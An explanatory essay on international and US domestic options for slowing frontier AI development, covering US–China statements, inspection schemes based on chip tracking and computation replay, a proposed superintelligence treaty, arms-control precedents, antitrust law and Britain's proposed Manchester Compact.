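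The US and Chinese governments both spoke in autumn 2026 about keeping people in control of AI. After a state visit in September, they announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side put this in a written statement. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

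None of this limits how fast anyone trains a model, since a country could keep people in charge of every military decision and still race. But the statements make it harder to assume that China would refuse any agreement, and nobody can know whether it would until someone makes a serious offer. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would use up part of the American lead to find out what China wants. Someone who thinks the lead is only two or three months, or that China would drag out the talks, could reasonably reject this plan.

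### How inspectors would check

Scher and colleagues describe a system for checking that nobody is secretly training a more powerful model. Inspectors would start by counting chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them, so governments could record new ones as they leave the factory. Finding those already sold would take sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a common Nvidia chip; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site.

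Next, inspectors would monitor the data centres. A site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because it uses roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Inspectors would need continuous physical access at first, but they could visit less often if engineers later built tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

The inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing, since developers would still be allowed to run existing models for customers but not to train much larger ones. One way is to have the developer record its calculations and let inspectors repeat a random sample. Mowshowitz points to MIRI research finding that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough information. If a developer falsified 5% of its records to hide a training run, inspectors who repeated the calculations in 60 randomly chosen records would have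 about a 95% chance of catching at least one false record (1 − 0.95^60).

These checks work less well as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use half of that capacity, so 16 unmonitored chips would need about four years to reach the limit. But better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If that continues for four more years, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^22, and the 16 chips could finish the training in less than three weeks. A single discovery can also bring a large reduction. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of progress at that rate.

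Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms too. This research is much harder to monitor than training, because a researcher can develop an idea on a whiteboard and test it on a few chips. Governments would rely on intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers, and would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument is weaker now that AI agents do so much of the work, since a secret project may need far fewer people.

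AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a simpler method: the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, without waiting for new monitoring technology. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), similarly treats embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access much like an employee's, as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

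Auditors inside a company might notice forbidden research that a chip count would miss, but they could not inspect a military laboratory they didn't know about. Chip tracking might reveal such a laboratory, so the two methods work better together. Both sides would find it hard to let in the other's auditors, because the auditors would see trade secrets and perhaps security weaknesses, and some might be spies.

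### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues presented their proposal at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe, which might take decades. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, and researchers could keep developing specialised AI for uses such as self-driving cars.

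The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and developers had already exceeded it with open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

If a country broke the rules, the coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the country's AI projects by other means. Such threats might deter a small country, but the United States and China have few safe ways to punish each other. Between them, the agreement would depend mostly on each expecting that if it cheated, the other would start racing again, as in the game with two developers.

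Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt the industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets and give governments powers they could abuse. They also admit that a secret state project might escape detection and that the political will for the treaty does not exist. They therefore suggest working up to it in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures.

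They believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they were writing before the events of 2026. They warned that if developers had already trained a model that could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections. Given how much research Claude already does at Anthropic, that warning may now apply, and the treaty could leave a large gap.

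### Missiles, germs and DNA

Arms control has worked best for things that inspectors can count. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The arrangement resembles the proposed monitoring of data centres and shows that rivals who deeply distrust each other can accept inspections. However, the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violating it.

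The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Research on germs for weapons can look much like vaccine research, and both fit inside an ordinary laboratory. Research on AI algorithms can also look like permitted work and be done in ordinary facilities, so the convention is a serious warning about the MIRI proposal's limits on such research, which are its least verifiable part.

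Negotiators can also leave out of an agreement whatever they cannot check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions. They could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those legal. An AI agreement could also begin with only the largest training runs. But the three countries moved their tests underground and kept improving their weapons, and AI developers would probably respond similarly by putting more effort into better algorithms.

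Scientists paused recombinant DNA experiments before the Asilomar conference without a treaty or inspectors. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants, and the halt lasted only months. Nobody had built a large business on the technique. By contrast, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. Asilomar is therefore a weak precedent for AI companies giving up their most valuable product for years.

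### Writing a slowdown into law

Congress could impose a slowdown on American developers without a treaty. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover existing systems. Any ban on precursors would have difficulty avoiding this, because it has to set a threshold below superintelligence and existing models already exceed human ability in some areas.

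Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. It would target the most dangerous research but would be hard to define, because self-improvement, as Amodei describes it, is a spectrum. At one end, developers have for years used AI to filter training data and make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, a model would build its successor without anyone intervening or understanding the result. A ban that covered the whole spectrum would stop ordinary engineering. If it covered only the far end, a company might be able to automate almost everything and keep one employee to approve the results.

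Under Amodei's waiting period, officials would not have to classify each research task, because a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones until the period ended. They would still have to decide what counts as significantly more capable. If each small improvement fell below the line, a developer could make ten without ever waiting. Lifland's estimate for the 60- to 90-day rule generously assumes that the rule applies to every improvement.

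AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting developers use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Inspectors can check when a model finished training more easily than how capable it is. They would still need records of which models developers used for research, and a rule for cases where a developer trains an old model further.

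Without a law, developers that agreed to slow down together could get into legal trouble, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that competition would endanger the public by encouraging shoddy work. A judge might be more lenient toward an agreement on safety tests than toward one to delay every company's next model. But an article in Lawfare argues that even uncertainty about the law discourages developers from working together on safety, and that policymakers could give them clearer protection.

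Companies may legally join in asking the US government for a rule that restricts them all, which is one good reason for the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" to have appealed to it. Congress could order the slowdown itself or exempt a specific agreement from antitrust law. An exemption should let officials supervise the agreement, because companies could use meetings about it to fix prices or keep out new competitors.

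States have less power to act. State legislators called in September 2026 for a mutual pacing framework, but the Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so they could not negotiate one with China. They could pass matching laws that took effect only once enough other states had joined. These laws might bind the main American developers, most of which are based in California, but they would not answer the objection about China.

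### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to begin with principles that many countries could accept. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

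The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot force its members to do anything. The compact's four subjects do not include a limit on training or on automated research, so a country could sign it and continue developing AI as fast as before. Its provisions on incidents and independent checks could still help with a later slowdown. If American and Chinese developers got used to reporting accidents and admitting outside evaluators, negotiators would have some evidence of each side's honesty before asking either to slow down.
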